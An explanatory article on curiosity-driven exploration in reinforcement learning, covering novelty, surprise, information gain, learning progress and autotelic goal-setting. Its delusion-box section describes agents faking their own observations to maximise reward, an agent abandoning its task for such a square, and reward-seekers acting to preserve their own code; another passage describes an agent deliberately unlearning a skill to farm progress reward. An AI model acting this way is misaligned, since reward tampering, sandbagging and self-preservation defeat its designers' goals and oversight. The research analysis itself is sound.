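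The agent's discount factor is 0.9, and it assigns a 25% chance to the second action paying from the start. Trying that action immediately is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the safe action, so the agent should explore. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, its probability that the action will never pay rises to about 99%. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent should give up, and it will never find out if the action begins to pay at step 150.

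Asymptotic optimality rules out this kind of permanent ignorance. Let V\* be the best value an agent could achieve from its present position, and V the value of what it actually does. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if V\* − V goes to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, meaning every world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. In the weak version, only the average of this difference over time has to go to zero. Neither version requires the agent to make up for past mistakes, so an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if nothing it could do there would help.

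*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proved that this guarantee is fatal in a world with traps. Suppose an agent presses a certain button five times in its life and never again. A second world is identical except that a sixth press brings maximal reward forever. The agent has the same experiences in both worlds, so it never makes the sixth press in the second world and misses the reward. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies to any finite number of presses, so an agent with the guarantee has to press the button infinitely often. It also has to repeat every other computable course of action in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

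The proof relies on what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, which is that the real world offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever. An agent that already had such reward would lose nothing by leaving the button alone.

If one of those courses of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. Over an unlimited time, its chance of survival is zero. The agent can survive indefinitely only if destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning that it never again has a recognisable opportunity with even a small fixed chance of bringing destruction about. The researchers call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer destroy itself. They proved a slightly weaker result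 for weakly optimal agents.

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state back to any other. That assumption holds for the Mario agent, which returned to the start of the game when it died, but not for a robot that drives off a roof.

The theorem applies to agents with the guarantee, and an agent that explores only as a means to another goal need not have it. Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for a Bayesian agent to stop exploring when further exploration isn't worth the risk. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although it bothered him that he might be missing something.

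They also built an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information it expects to gain from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. They tested it on a grid of 100 squares, where an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over about 7% of its steps and, averaged over 20 runs, earned more than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Its safety guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee could still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it drew the wrong conclusion from its observations.

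## Curiosity as a reward for novelty, surprise and information

Mentee explored only to earn more reward later. For a curious agent, exploring is itself rewarding, so it may keep exploring even if nothing it finds will ever be useful. Researchers use "curiosity" to refer to at least three different rewards: for novelty, surprise and information gain. These rewards often lead to the same behaviour, but not in a world that contains randomness.

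### Three quantities with one name

Novelty is how rarely the agent has met a state before. The simplest novelty bonus is

r = β / √N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits to state *s*, including the present one, and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1.

This doesn't work for camera images, because hardly any image occurs twice and every count would stay at 1. A pseudo-count gets around the problem with a model that estimates how probable each image is, given the images so far. Let ρ be the probability of an image before the model learns from it once more, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. If the model simply counted *n* images, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N gives

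N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

The agent can use the same formula with a model that generalises between similar images. If the model's probability for an image rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is about 1.9, as though the agent had seen the image about twice.

Surprise depends on the probability p(o) that the agent's model gave to an observation *o* before it came:

surprise = −log₂ p(o)

An observation with a probability of one eighth has a surprise of 3 bits. For images, researchers usually use the prediction error instead, the squared distance between the predicted and actual observations. If the model predicts an image plus normally distributed noise of fixed variance, the surprise is a constant plus a multiple of the squared error.

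Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. The agent gives each hypothesis ν about how the world works a probability w(ν), and after the observation this becomes w(ν|o). The gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and the old beliefs:

information gain = Σ w(ν|o) log₂ [w(ν|o) / w(ν)]

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter define information gain as the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. On average, this equals the divergence of the agent's new beliefs from its old ones, but the two can differ for a single observation. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of one of two hypotheses, and an observation lowers its confidence to 50%. Its entropy rises by 0.53 bits, which counts as a negative gain. The divergence is a positive 0.74 bits, since the agent has learned that it was too confident.

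### Two coins

Suppose an agent tosses a coin that it knows to be fair. It then tosses a trick coin, which is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. In the table, each face is a state and β is 1.

| Toss | Surprise | Information gain | Novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, first toss | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |
| Fair coin, hundredth toss | 1 bit | 0 | about 0.14 |
| Trick coin, first toss | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
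| Trick coin, second toss | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Trick coin, hundredth toss | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The agent learns nothing from tossing the fair coin, although the results are always unpredictable. A single toss of the trick coin is enough for the agent to learn everything about it. If the coin lands on heads, the probability that it is two-headed rises from one half to 1, which is a gain of 1 bit. The novelty bonus tracks neither unpredictability nor information gain, since it is still 0.71 for the second toss of the trick coin, when the agent already knows the result.

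Most of what an agent encounters lies between these coins. If a coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally probable at first, the first toss gives 0.28 bits of information about the bias on average. After 100 tosses split evenly between heads and tails, the next toss gives only about 0.007 bits, though its surprise is still 1 bit.

In general, by the agent's own estimate,

average surprise = average information gain + average noise

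where noise is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the true hypothesis. For the fair coin this is 1 = 0 + 1, and for the first toss of the trick coin it is 1 = 1 + 0. In a world without randomness the noise is zero, so an agent that seeks surprise also seeks information. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both kinds of agent eventually act optimally, each by its own standard, in every deterministic computable environment. In random environments, noise distracts the agent that seeks surprise.

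### Prediction error: the curiosity module

Pathak and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with leaves moving in a breeze. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels could watch a tree forever, because it would never learn to predict where each leaf goes. Their solution was to have the agent predict a summary of the screen that leaves out such details. Their intrinsic curiosity module works in four steps:

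1. An encoder turns the current screen and the next one into lists of 288 numbers, φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁).
2. An inverse model looks at both lists and guesses which action the agent took between them. The encoder learns to make this guess easier.
3. A forward model takes φ(sₜ) and the action, and predicts φ(sₜ₊₁).
4. The agent receives a reward proportional to the squared distance between the predicted and the actual φ(sₜ₊₁).

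The leaves don't help the inverse model infer the action, so the encoder isn't trained to represent them. The inverse model also prevents the encoder from turning every screen into the same list. An encoder trained only to make prediction easy could do that, and the error would then be zero everywhere.

Pathak and colleagues wanted the summary to include whatever the agent controls and whatever can affect the agent, such as a car that somebody else drives. Their training method ensures only part of this, because the summary could omit a car that doesn't help reveal the agent's actions, even if the car is about to hit the agent.

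They tested the module on a VizDoom map of nine rooms, where the game gave a reward only for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, it learned the task with the module but not without curiosity. From 350 steps away, an agent whose curiosity reward came from errors in predicting pixels also failed, while the full module led to a perfect score in 66% of runs (presumably two out of three, since each method had three runs). When they replaced 40% of the image with white noise, the full module still led to a perfect score from 270 steps away, but the pixel version did much worse. They also tried replacing the curiosity reward with random numbers, and none of those agents reached the vest.

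With no reward from the game, the agent crossed more than 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros. It could not get past a pit at 38%, which required a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

Some of its skills carried over to other levels. Without further training, the agent covered an average distance of 319 in the third level, compared with 12 for an agent that had trained there from scratch for 1.5 million iterations. But when the first agent continued to train in the third level with curiosity as its only reward, its average fell to 98. Pathak and colleagues explain that it couldn't get past a difficult point and had already learned to predict what came before that point. It therefore received almost no reward, and its policy slowly got worse, which they compare to boredom.

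### Random network distillation

Yuri Burda and other researchers proposed a simpler bonus in 2018. Random network distillation doesn't predict what the agent's actions will do, and needs only two neural networks:

1. A target network with random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers. Its weights never change.
2. A predictor network learns to produce the same numbers for the screens the agent visits.
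3. The agent's reward for a screen is the squared distance between the two outputs.

When the agent enters an unfamiliar room, the predictor has not been trained on similar screens, so its error is large. After many visits the error is small. The target always gives the same output for the same screen, so randomness in the game doesn't prevent the predictor from learning. The reward is technically a prediction error, but it therefore measures novelty, and Aubret and colleagues classify the method with the novelty methods.

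This suggests that an agent that predicts the next screen will fail half the time with the fair coin, however long it practises. With random network distillation, the predictor should learn the target's output for both heads and tails, because it sees each picture many times.

### VIME

Rein Houthooft and other researchers introduced VIME (variational information maximizing exploration) in 2016. It approximates information gain because a large neural network can't list every hypothesis about the world and update each one exactly.

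In an ordinary world model, each weight in the network is a single number. VIME gives each weight a probability distribution with a mean and a standard deviation, so the model also represents how unsure the agent is. After an observation, the algorithm adjusts these distributions to fit what the agent saw. The reward is the divergence between the new distributions and the old ones:

r = KL(weights after ‖ weights before)

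A change in a weight produces a larger reward if the model's uncertainty about it was low. If the mean of a weight moves by 0.5 while its standard deviation stays at 1, the divergence is 0.18 bits. If the standard deviation stays at 0.1, the same move gives a divergence of 18 bits. With a fair coin, the model soon learns that heads and tails are equally likely. Its weights then hardly change and the reward disappears, although the agent still can't predict the next toss.

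Pathak and colleagues compared their module with VIME on the VizDoom task with the nearer start. Their agent scored 100% on average and the VIME agent scored 46%, but the two agents used different learning algorithms. Without any bonus, VIME's learning algorithm reached 26% and theirs reached 0%. The comparison therefore shows that both bonuses helped, but it is weaker evidence about which is better.

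### Games with few rewards or none

Burda and colleagues trained curious agents on 48 Atari games without rewarding them for points. Agents that predicted features from an inverse model still earned more points than a random player in about 75% of the games, and those that predicted features from a fixed random network did so in about 70%. This is partly because game designers usually give points for reaching new places and surviving long enough to see them.

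Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test for exploration because points are hard to find. In the first room, the player has to climb down ladders and jump over a skull to fetch a key, and can lose a life with one mistake. The following scores come from Aubret and colleagues' survey.

| Method | What the bonus rewards | Score | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error with inverse-model features | Surprise | about 160 | 100 million |
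| Pseudo-counts | Novelty | 3,459 | 100 million |
| Random network distillation | Novelty | 8,152 | 490 million |
| Never Give Up | Novelty | 16,800 | 3,500 million |

Never Give Up combines random network distillation with an inverse model and trains several policies. Random network distillation had already beaten the average human score. But the highest score in the survey, 58,175, came from an agent that learned by imitation.

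The table makes prediction error look worse than it is. The prediction-error score comes from Burda and colleagues' study, whose agents were not rewarded for scoring points. The agents with random network distillation were rewarded for points as well as novelty, and they trained for almost five times as long.

These scores are now dated. Two studies from 2025 and 2026 give curiosity a smaller role. Rentschler and Roberts used no curiosity bonus, and Ashok and colleagues used curiosity to collect material for written guides.

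### The noisy-TV problem

An agent rewarded for surprise has an incentive to stay in front of a screen that shows random images. Suppose a television shows one of 30 pictures at random whenever the agent presses a button. Each press brings log₂ 30, or about 4.9, bits of surprise, and this never declines. A corridor that turns left or right with equal probability brings only 1 bit, once. White noise brings far more than either. If each of 42 × 42 pixels is black or white at random, every new image brings 1,764 bits.

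Burda and colleagues tested this by putting a television on a wall in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Agents rewarded for prediction error learned to reach the goal much more slowly with the television than without it. After long training, some of them eventually reached the goal consistently.

The inverse-model features did not prevent the problem in the maze, although they had worked against white noise in Pathak and colleagues' test, where the agent had no influence on the noise. In the maze, the picture changed when the agent used the remote control, so a change of picture showed which action it had taken. Encoding the screen therefore helped to predict the action, but it also meant that the forward model had to predict a random picture. Inverse-model features work only against randomness that the agent can't trigger.

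Counting visits solves the problem if the pictures repeat. After 3,000 presses, the agent has seen each of the 30 pictures about 100 times, and the novelty bonus has fallen to 0.1. But white noise never repeats, and agents that count states can get stuck on it too, as Pathak and colleagues point out. Random network distillation might avoid this if the predictor learned what all such images have in common, but nothing guarantees that it will.

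Information gain addresses the cause, because it excludes the part of surprise that comes from noise. Once the agent knows that each of the 30 pictures comes up with equal probability, another press changes its beliefs very little. But this works only if the agent considers it possible that the pictures are random. An agent that believed only in deterministic worlds would treat every picture as a clue to a hidden rule. It would keep eliminating rules and counting each elimination as information.

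A practical approximation is to train several world models on the same experience and reward the agent where they disagree. On random pictures, all the models tend towards the same average prediction, so their disagreement fades even though their errors remain large. Aubret and colleagues list such ensembles among the methods for information gain. Learning progress, which rewards the agent when its prediction errors fall, is another attempt to solve the problem.

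### The ideal knowledge-seeker

An agent with unlimited computing power would not need any of these approximations. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent, considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those that a short program can describe, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* replaces the reward with the goal of exploring the world completely and optimally, which needs no teacher. His first knowledge-seeking agents looked for observations to which they assigned low probability, so strictly speaking they sought surprise.

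Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, based the agent on information gain instead. They showed that it doesn't count noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. An agent that fell into a bare pit would soon run out of things to learn there and couldn't learn anything elsewhere. Presumably it avoids only actions that it already believes could lead to a trap.

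An agent that starts with finite uncertainty can't expect to gain information forever. If it considers 1,024 hypotheses equally probable, it has 10 bits of uncertainty and can't expect to learn more than 10 bits in total about which one is true. Cohen and colleagues describe two reward-seeking agents that make use of this. BayesExp explores like a knowledge-seeker whenever it expects to learn more than a certain threshold, which falls over time. Inq is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Both explore less often as they have less left to learn. Both are asymptotically optimal, so Cohen and colleagues' theorem about destruction and incapacitation applies to them.

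Aslanides and colleagues tested knowledge-seeking agents in mazes on a grid of 100 squares, one of which gave a reward with a probability of 0.75 on each visit. When the maze contained a square that produced random observations, the surprise-seekers got "hooked on noise" and stopped exploring, while the information-seeker kept exploring.

The size of the difference depended on what the agents already knew. If only the dispenser's location was unknown, an agent had nothing left to learn once it found the dispenser. The surprise-seekers then stayed there, because the random rewards were the only thing they couldn't predict, while the information-seeker wandered at random and covered only slightly more of the maze. If the agents also had to discover the layout, the information-seeker explored far more than the others. In one run it walked away from the dispenser and had covered over 90% of the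 maze by step 440.

These agents were far from the ideal. Even a grid of 36 squares, each either empty or a wall, has about 70 billion possible layouts, so the researchers couldn't have an agent consider every maze separately. They gave the agents simplified models and let them plan only six steps ahead.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider an agent that can rewrite its own observations. A robot might, for example, install a program between its camera and the rest of its software. In their model, one part of each action acts on the world, and the other is a program for a "delusion box", which transforms each observation before the agent receives it. At first the box leaves observations unchanged.

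They discuss four agents that differ mainly in their utility function, the quantity each of them maximises.

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward signal in its observations | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Produces a predictable sequence |
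| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible worlds | Doesn't use it consistently |

For the reward-seeker, let P be the probability it gives to the existence of the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Using the box is worth more than P, because the agent gets the maximum reward if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

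P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box needs to be 67% sure that the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 needs to be 91% sure. An agent that does well without the box therefore needs more evidence, but it can gather that evidence by exploring.

Aslanides (2017) simulated a similar problem in *AIXIjs*. A reward-seeking agent searched a maze for a reward dispenser until it came within six steps of a square that would alter its observations. It then abandoned the search and went straight to that square. From then on, every observation brought the maximum reward, and the agent stopped doing anything useful.

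A knowledge-seeking agent's utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total probability of all the worlds consistent with its history so far. It does well when its observations rule out as many of these worlds as possible. Suppose eight worlds are left, all of which contain a delusion box. If the agent programs the box to show a blue screen, it will see a blue screen in all eight and rule out none. An unaltered view might leave only one, so the agent has a reason to look at the real world.

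Ring and Orseau offer this as a "statement" with an "argument", not as a theorem with a proof. Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), notes that their arguments about the other three agents aren't complete proofs either. The statement about the knowledge-seeker covers only an ideal version that already knows which environment it is in when it plans. Ring and Orseau expect an agent that still has to learn this to behave similarly, but they don't prove it. "Not consistently" also allows occasional use of the box, and a knowledge-seeking agent would have a reason to find out how the box works.

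The argument also assumes a world without randomness. This knowledge-seeker, like Orseau's first ones, looks for improbable observations. If the box had a source of true randomness, the agent could turn it into a noisy television and never run out of surprise. Rewarding information gain instead would remove that incentive. An agent with limited computing power might not even need true randomness, because it could program the box to show a sequence that looks random but follows a fixed rule. An ideal agent would predict the sequence, since it wrote the program, but a neural network rewarded for prediction error might fail at every step and collect its reward. The result for the ideal knowledge-seeker therefore doesn't carry over to curious agents such as the Mario player.

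Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code. A reward-seeker with a delusion box already has the maximum reward, so it only needs to keep its code intact. They argue that under certain conditions it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival. The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, because it can't choose informative actions without it. But survival alone gives it no new observations, so it has to keep exploring, though more cautiously than an agent that can't die.

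They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for artificial general intelligence, since it does what its designers intended. This is a reason to choose it only if the designers want knowledge and nothing else. The information-seeker in the maze also behaved as intended when it walked away from the dispenser, but that would be a poor result for designers who wanted it to stay there.

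To keep agents with other goals from deluding themselves, Hibbard proposes that an agent first learn a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculate its utility from the state of that model. A delivery robot's utility, for example, would depend on where its model places the parcel. The robot would gain nothing by faking an image of a delivered parcel, because its model would include the faking. The designers would have to describe the parcel well enough in advance for the robot to recognise it in a model it hasn't learned yet. Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples but doesn't claim a proof for agents in general.

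## Learning progress and goals the agent sets itself

An agent that seeks surprise can get stuck looking at random pictures because its prediction errors never fall. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, writes that his first curious agents, from 1990, had this weakness. He rewarded them in proportion to their prediction errors, optimistically assuming that a predictor with large errors would improve. In 1991 he began rewarding improvement in the predictions instead.

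### Rewarding the fall in error

Learning progress is the fall in an agent's error over a window of practice:

learning progress = error at the start of the window − error at the end

Suppose an agent can practise three kinds of prediction: whether a lamp is on, where a rolling ball will stop, and which digit a random generator will show next. Its error is the share of predictions it gets wrong.

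| Activity | Error before | Error after | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp (mastered) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ball (learnable) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Random digits (noise) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

An agent that seeks errors chooses the digits and stays with them forever, while one that seeks progress chooses the ball. If every further window of practice cuts the error by another third, the second agent's progress with the ball falls to 0.13, then 0.09, then 0.06, and by the eighth window it is below 0.01. The agent then needs a new activity, because the ball is hardly more attractive than the lamp or the digits.

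### Compression progress

Schmidhuber's own version of the idea is compression progress. The agent stores its whole history of actions and observations and keeps looking for a shorter description of it. Its reward is the number of bits it saves.

Suppose the agent's history is 1,000 binary digits that alternate between 0 and 1, which take up 1,000 bits when stored one by one. If the agent notices the pattern and replaces the digits with a 50-bit program that prints them, it earns a reward of 950, one for each bit saved. Another 1,000 digits of the same kind earn it almost nothing, because the program already captures the pattern. A thousand tosses of a fair coin would almost certainly earn it nothing, because there is no pattern to find.

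Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, gives the general form:

reward = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)

Here C is the number of bits needed to describe the model and correct its mistakes. Both models have to describe the same history, including the latest observation. Otherwise an agent could appear to improve just by walking from a noisy room into a dark one. Counting the size of the model keeps the agent from gaining by memorising everything, because a model that contains the entire history makes no mistakes but is as long as the history.

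The two kinds of progress are closely related, because an observation the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode. If a better model raises the probability of each of 1,000 observations from 0.5 to 0.9, their description shrinks from 1,000 bits to about 152, plus any increase in the length of the model's own description. Both rewards depend on how fast the model improves, not on how good it is, so both are zero for a mastered activity and for noise. In Schmidhuber's examples, a robot that always sits in the dark and one that watches white noise should both get bored.

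Checking a new model against all the data from an agent's lifetime takes longer as the data accumulates, so the systems Schmidhuber had built by 2010 used only part of it. Learning progress is usually calculated from recent errors in one activity.

Whether data is noise also depends on the learner. The digits of π look random to any simple statistical method, although a short program can print them. An agent that searches for programs could make a great deal of progress on them, while one that only counts how often each digit occurs would make none.

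Schmidhuber extends the principle to music, jokes and science, mostly on anecdotal evidence, such as noticing himself grin as he learned to juggle. He recommends building the reward into agents with limited computing time as a shortcut, and admits that he is ignoring cases where curiosity does harm.

### How progress can mislead

An agent has to estimate its error from a limited number of attempts. Suppose it makes ten guesses at the random digits in one window and ten in the next. In about one in eight comparisons, luck alone makes its error appear to fall by 0.2 or more, which is as much as it really fell with the ball. With 100 guesses in each window, this almost never happens, but the agent then takes ten times as long to notice real progress.

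A slow start causes the opposite mistake. If an agent needs 200 attempts at a task before its error begins to fall, the first 100 look like noise, and an agent that relies on past progress will give up. The usual remedy is to choose some activities at random, so that the agent occasionally retries each one.

An agent may also benefit from predicting its progress instead of measuring it afterwards. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, red boxes contain new patterns that are easy to learn, while blue boxes contain white noise. After opening a few of each, an agent can learn to look for the next unopened red box before it has made any progress with that box.

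Switching between activities can look like learning progress. When the agent in the table turns from the random digits to the lamp, its error falls from 0.90 to 0.05 without any learning. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) points out that a robot rewarded for such drops would concentrate on sudden switches and neglect the activities themselves. The robot should therefore compare its errors only with earlier errors in similar situations.

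An agent might even get worse on purpose. Suppose it lets its error with the ball rise from 0.40 to 0.60 and then learns the skill again. It gets a reward of 0.20 each time it does this if only improvements count, but no net reward if losses count as well. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) proves a general version of this. When every model faces the same fixed test and losses count, the rewards add up to the first error minus the last, whatever happened in between. If the error on the test is never more than Δ away from the true error, the agent's total reward can exceed its true progress by at most 2Δ, however long it keeps going. Schmidhuber's reward doesn't cancel out in this way, because the history it uses keeps growing.

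### A robot on a play mat

Oudeyer and colleagues built a robot that avoids several of these mistakes. Their algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, works as follows:

1. The robot treats all combinations of sensor readings and actions as one region at first. Whenever a region has collected about 250 examples, the algorithm splits it in two, so that each part contains more similar outcomes.
2. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors.
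3. To measure progress in a region, the robot averages about 25 recent errors and subtracts the result from the same average 15 predictions earlier.
4. The robot considers a number of possible actions and picks one from the region with the most recent progress. Some of the time it acts at random.

The first experiment used a toy and a simulated robot with two wheels and a loudspeaker. Some of the robot's sounds made the toy wander at random, others made it stop, and others made it jump to the robot. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy. After about 250 steps, it concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump, because the distance was then always close to zero and easy to predict. Once it had learned to predict this, it moved on to the sounds that stopped the toy, where the distance depended on how the robot drove. It largely avoided the sounds that made the toy wander.

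The researchers then compared how well different robots learned to predict the distance to a stopped toy. A robot that acted at random was ahead at first, because the curious robot was still practicing with the easier sounds. After about 3,000 actions, the curious robot switched to the stopped toy and soon overtook the random one. Over 100 repetitions, the curious robot reached its final accuracy about 2.6 times as fast as the random robot.

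The main experiment used an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with toys. The robot couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, bite, and bash with a leg. It could detect whether an object was in view, in its mouth, or swinging in front of it. It had no built-in information linking these signals to its movements, and it got no reward for biting or bashing a toy.

In the run that the paper describes in detail, the robot began with random actions and then went through these phases:

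1. It looked around without biting or bashing.
2. It bit in all directions, mostly at nothing.
3. It bashed in all directions.
4. It looked back and forth around one of the toys.
5. It bit the toy that it could bite, and returned to this a little later.
6. It bashed the toy that it could bash.

A run took most of a day, so the researchers recorded several thousand actions, trained a model of the play mat on them and ran the experiment 200 times in simulation. In 34% of the runs, the robot first looked around and later progressed from aimless to well-aimed movements in both biting and bashing. Every run included a period when the robot regularly succeeded at biting, and 78% included one when it regularly succeeded at bashing.

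The order makes sense given how much there was to learn, since looking depends on two settings, biting on three and bashing on four. Nobody had programmed the robot to start with the simplest. But its designers had given it the movements for biting and bashing, so it learned only where to aim them.

### From prediction to competence

The AIBO earned rewards for improving its predictions, whether or not it hit anything. If it had learned to predict every miss perfectly, it could have stopped trying to bite before it ever caught a toy. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes such knowledge-based motives from competence-based ones, which concern how well an agent can achieve its goals.

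An autotelic agent invents goals and practises them without an assignment. It repeats four steps:

1. Invent a goal, such as "put the red block in the bowl", together with a way to tell whether it has succeeded.
2. Attempt it.
3. Learn from the attempt and update its estimated success rate.
4. Choose the next goal, with a preference for those where the success rate is changing fastest.

The agent calculates learning progress as before, but uses successes instead of errors. A goal whose success rate has just risen from 10% to 30% gets more practice than one stuck at 0% or settled at 95%. The agent can do this without external reward, but it needs a source of goals.

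### Skills that differ in their outcomes

Skill discovery gives an agent goals that nobody has described in advance. The agent learns a different behaviour for each of a set of numbered skills, so that an observer could identify the skill from the outcome alone. Aubret and colleagues list DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") as one such method.

In a typical version, a second network sees the state that the agent has reached and guesses the number *z* of the skill. The agent's reward is

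r = log₂ q(z|s) − log₂ p(z)

where q(z|s) is the probability that the network gives to the correct skill in state *s*, and p(z) is the probability with which the agent picked that skill. With four equally likely skills, a blind guess gives q = 0.25 and a reward of zero. If the network is certain and correct, the reward is 2 bits.

Suppose a robot has four skills in an empty room. If each skill takes it to a different corner, the mutual information between skill and outcome is 2 bits. If two of them lead to the same corner, the mutual information drops to 1.5 bits, so the robot has a reason to change where one of them leads.

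However, the outcomes only have to be different, not useful. Four skills that leave the robot at points one centimetre apart would also earn 2 bits if the network could distinguish those points. Novelty search had a similar problem in the maze without outer walls.

### PowerPlay

PowerPlay, an algorithm that Schmidhuber proposed in 2011, sets a stricter condition. It searches for a new task and a change to the agent's program at the same time, and it accepts the pair only if

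- the old program can't solve the new task
- the changed program can
- the changed program still solves every earlier task.

The search tries simple pairs first, so the agent always adds something just beyond what it can already do. Solving an old task faster or with a shorter program can also count as a new task, which is a form of compression progress.

The last condition prevents the agent from forgetting, but checking it can take a lot of computation. If a program can already solve 1,000 tasks, the algorithm has to make sure that the program could still solve all of them after each proposed change, unless it can show that the change affects only a few. The conditions also don't require a task to be worth solving, so an agent that has learned to add numbers up to 100 might go on to learn to add numbers up to 101.

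### Estimating progress on thousands of goals

An agent with many goals can't practically keep testing itself on all of them to see where it is improving. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to estimate progress. The model predicts the agent's current chance of success from a goal's description. An earlier copy of the model predicts what that chance was some time ago, and the difference between the two is the estimated progress. Because the model represents similar descriptions in similar ways, success at growing one plant also changes its estimates for other plants.

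The agent was a small language model that practised in a text game called Little-Zoo, which had 25,000 goals. It could pick up objects, grow plants, and use what it had grown to raise herbivores and then carnivores. Four fifths of the goals were impossible, for example because there was no water for the plants. Only one goal in a thousand involved carnivores.

After 500,000 attempts, the agent with MAGELLAN succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category. No other method did this without help from experts. But an agent that tracked its progress on groups of goals defined by experts learned faster, mainly because one group contained all the impossible goals and the agent could ignore it. The agent with MAGELLAN had to learn which goals were impossible.

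It could also estimate success rates for goals it had never practised, with an average error of 0.11, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately and 0.09 for the expert groups. Gaven and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small model and controlled game to real-world learning.

MAGELLAN measures progress by the size of the change in the agent's ability, regardless of direction, so a goal also gets more practice when the agent is forgetting how to reach it. The agent has no incentive to forget, because it is rewarded for reaching the goal, and progress only determines which goal comes next. The game supplies all 25,000 goals, so the agent doesn't invent any.

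### Judging what is interesting

Even a perfect measure of progress would leave an agent with far too many goals. It could keep learning to arrange cutlery in slightly different ways, making some progress with each new arrangement. That example comes from *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), which gives a language model a list of what the agent can already do and uses it to label the remaining tasks as interesting or boring. Training favours tasks with high learning progress, but the algorithm multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001.

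They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 15 tasks they considered interesting and 90 they considered boring. The boring tasks were mostly repetitions, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. A second test used BabyAI, where an agent follows written instructions in a small grid of rooms. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

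| How training chose tasks | Crafter, all tasks learned | Crafter, interesting tasks learned | BabyAI, tasks learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| Learning progress and the language model | 82 | 14 | 8 |

Learning progress made the largest difference in Crafter, and the language model added to it. The agent hardly practised the boring tasks but still learned more of them, presumably because an agent that can reliably collect wood can also collect seven pieces. In BabyAI, 8 out of 1,364 tasks was still very few.

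In a third experiment, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 generated the tasks for a simulated robot in a kitchen. Given lists of what the robot could and couldn't do, GPT-4 proposed tasks such as slicing a potato and wrote the code that checked whether the robot had succeeded. The robot learned more tasks this way than with randomly generated ones. But Zhang and colleagues had prompted GPT-4 for tasks that were both learnable and interesting, and most of the random tasks were too hard, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of interesting tasks from that of easier ones.

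### Borrowed interest

The agent in OMNI follows the tastes of the people whose writing trained the language model, so an obvious objection is that the agent itself isn't interested in anything. Zhang and colleagues agree that the tastes come from people and consider this an advantage. They argue that agents can satisfy every formula for interestingness tried so far without doing anything interesting, whereas people recognise an interesting task when they see one and have written a great deal about what interests them.

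In the Crafter experiments, the researchers decided which tasks were boring, and the language model did almost as well as an ideal judge they had built for comparison. This shows that the model's judgments of which tasks were boring matched theirs and were useful in this game, but it can't show whether the model's judgments are good in general. The language model still helped when the researchers made the boring tasks differently, by combining two interesting ones or rewording them.

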